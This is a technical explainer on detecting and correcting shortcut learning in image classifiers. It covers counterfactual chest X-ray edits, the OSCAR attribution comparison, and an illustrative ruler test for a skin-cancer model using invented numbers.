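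Weng and colleagues acknowledge that a generator can learn the same correlation as the classifier under test. If pacemakers usually accompany enlarged hearts, a generator asked to remove a pacemaker might also shrink the heart, and the prediction would then change for a legitimate reason, the smaller heart. To reduce this risk, they trained the steering classifier for the medical images only on patients with the disease. Some edits still changed more than the intended feature. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents another editor for chest X-rays, notes that earlier text-guided editing produced hallucinated content and that radiologists had not evaluated the results.

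Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, edit the direction from which the X-ray was taken, a feature with no outline. They trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, with an increasingly strong link between fluid and direction in the training data. As the link grew stronger, the fraction of predictions that changed when they reversed the direction rose from 11% to 47%. The AUC on real images was between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten, so it was little help in detecting this reliance on direction.

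The 11% comes from a classifier trained without the link, so it is a better baseline than zero. The team's checks suggest that reversing the direction may have altered some signs of fluid or made them harder to read, which could partly explain the 11%. After the generator reversed the direction, a separate classifier detected the new direction in 99.6% of images, but its fluid prediction matched the original label in only 72.6%, compared with 82.7% after edits to the patient's apparent age. On another dataset, the generator could remove medical devices, but the separate classifier's predictions matched the intended result of device edits in only 72.9% of cases.

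The method also assumes that the researchers have recorded every common cause of the features they edit. Xing and colleagues accept that real data probably violate this assumption.

In the same study, adding generated images with the direction reversed to the training data kept the rate of changed predictions at 11.5% under the strongest bias, compared with 59.3% for an untreated classifier. This is encouraging, but the edited test images apparently came from the same kind of generator as the added training images, so the classifier may have learned to ignore the generator's version of the change more thoroughly than the real one. Testing a classifier after this kind of correction therefore requires real images or a different editor.

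### Comparing the tested model with two others

A reference model can also make heatmaps more informative when nobody can edit the suspected feature. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which compares the tested model with a balanced baseline and a model trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. The same group later applied a newer version of this three-model comparison to known shortcuts in ResNets and vision transformers.

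For each model, OSCAR takes each region's median rank over all the test images. The *partial correlation* then measures how closely the tested model's median ranks match the attribute model's, after controlling for the baseline's.

The team built strong shortcuts into three datasets. Of 10,000 photographs of faces, all but 50 showed either a blond woman or a man who wasn't blond. In 10,000 chest X-rays, fluid around the lungs was just as closely linked to sex. In brain scans, most of the healthy people were women and most of those with Alzheimer's disease were men. The partial correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for the faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans, depending on the network and the regions.

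When the team raised the proportion of exceptions in steps to 40%, worst-group accuracy improved and the partial correlation fell, approaching zero for X-rays and becoming negative for faces. A probe could still read the person's sex from the network almost as well as before. For one network trained on faces, the probe's AUC was 0.982 with the strongest shortcut and 0.972 after balanced training. The partial correlation therefore tracked how much the networks used the shortcut much better than the probe's performance did.

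The team also used these results to try to change the network's behaviour, reducing activations in regions that agreed with the attribute model and increasing them in regions that agreed with the baseline. For one network trained on faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. Making the same adjustments in the wrong places gave 21.1% on average, so the locations mattered. On X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with one network and fell by 1.3 with another.

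These experiments varied the training data and did not apply a correction that targets heatmaps, so they don't show whether OSCAR would detect a network that had learned to produce low attribution while still using the artifact. OSCAR also requires the images to line up, so that a region means the same thing in each. It averages over the whole dataset, which can hide a shortcut that affects only some images.

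The 2026 follow-up by Achara and colleagues addresses the averaging by making the comparison separately for each image. It then sorts the resulting maps into recurring patterns, usually eight per dataset. In one pattern in faces, the ten most typical images showed mostly blond people and mostly men. Blond men were rare in training, and the network got nine of the ten images wrong. The team ranked new images by the error rates of their patterns, and the top fifth contained well over a fifth of all errors. An auditor can use this ranking to decide which images to inspect first.

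Masking the shortcut regions gave less clear results. In photographs of birds against land or water, the team covered the eighth of each picture most closely linked to the shortcut. This raised a vision transformer's accuracy by 1.1 points but left the gap between the best and worst groups about the same. The rest of the picture probably still showed whether the background was land or water. The team calls such masking tests inconclusive, partly because the masks make the pictures unlike anything in the training data.

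Another experiment repeatedly suppressed the shortcut regions inside the network and recalculated the heatmaps. After five rounds on the bird photographs, the average partial correlation was −0.02, which alone would suggest that the shortcut was gone. The gap between the best and worst groups had fallen from 41.6 to about 24 points, but the model trained on balanced data had a gap of only 6. The suppression itself may have caused some of the remaining errors. Still, the near-zero correlation did not mean that the network behaved like one without the shortcut.

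### A check with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital has retrained a skin classifier that used rulers as a sign of cancer. The team can check the result as follows.

1. They compute the ruler's share on real photographs with rulers, using the same masks and settings for both models. It falls from 60% to 6%.
2. They choose 400 photographs of benign moles without rulers or other known artifacts, all of which both models classify correctly.
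3. They insert a ruler beside each mole and count how many predictions change to "malignant", as in the spurious score. The original model changes 348 of them, or 87%, and the corrected model 96, or 24%.
4. They replace the ruler with a neutral patch of the same size in the same place. This changes 12 predictions, or 3%, in each model.

The corrected model still uses the ruler. The standard error of the 24% is about 2 points, so chance can't explain the difference from 3%. Allowing for the neutral patch, the correction reduced the ruler's effect by three quarters, from 84 to 21 points, while the ruler's share of the heatmap attribution fell by nine tenths.

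The original model's result shows that the inserted rulers looked enough like real ones to trigger the shortcut. If that model had changed only 5% of its predictions, a low figure after the correction would have been weak evidence that the correction worked. If the correction used inserted rulers, the team also needs to check accuracy on real photographs of benign moles with rulers, since the model may have learned to ignore only the inserted kind.

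The team can supplement the insertion test by calculating the share of heatmap attribution that falls on the ruler. This works on every real photograph with a ruler, including worn, tilted or half-hidden rulers that nobody has tried to imitate. If the share is high for one type of ruler, the team has a reason to insert that type next.

Heatmaps also help when the tests disagree. Suppose inserted rulers change 24% of predictions, but the model does equally well on real benign moles with and without rulers. If the attribution in the 96 pictures whose predictions changed lies along the border of the inserted patch, the team should suspect the editing and repeat the test with a more cleanly inserted ruler. If it lies on the ruler's markings, the real photographs with rulers may show moles that are easier to recognise as benign, which would hide the ruler's effect.

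If the corrected skin classifier does badly on real photographs with rulers but hardly reacts to inserted ones, it may be relying on another artifact in those photographs. Heatmaps can help find it. Moayeri and colleagues sorted photographs by how little of the heatmap fell on the object, and found networks responding to water in pictures of ships and to branches in pictures of birds. If the skin classifier's heatmaps highlighted dark corners, for example, the team would then need to test the corners by editing them too.
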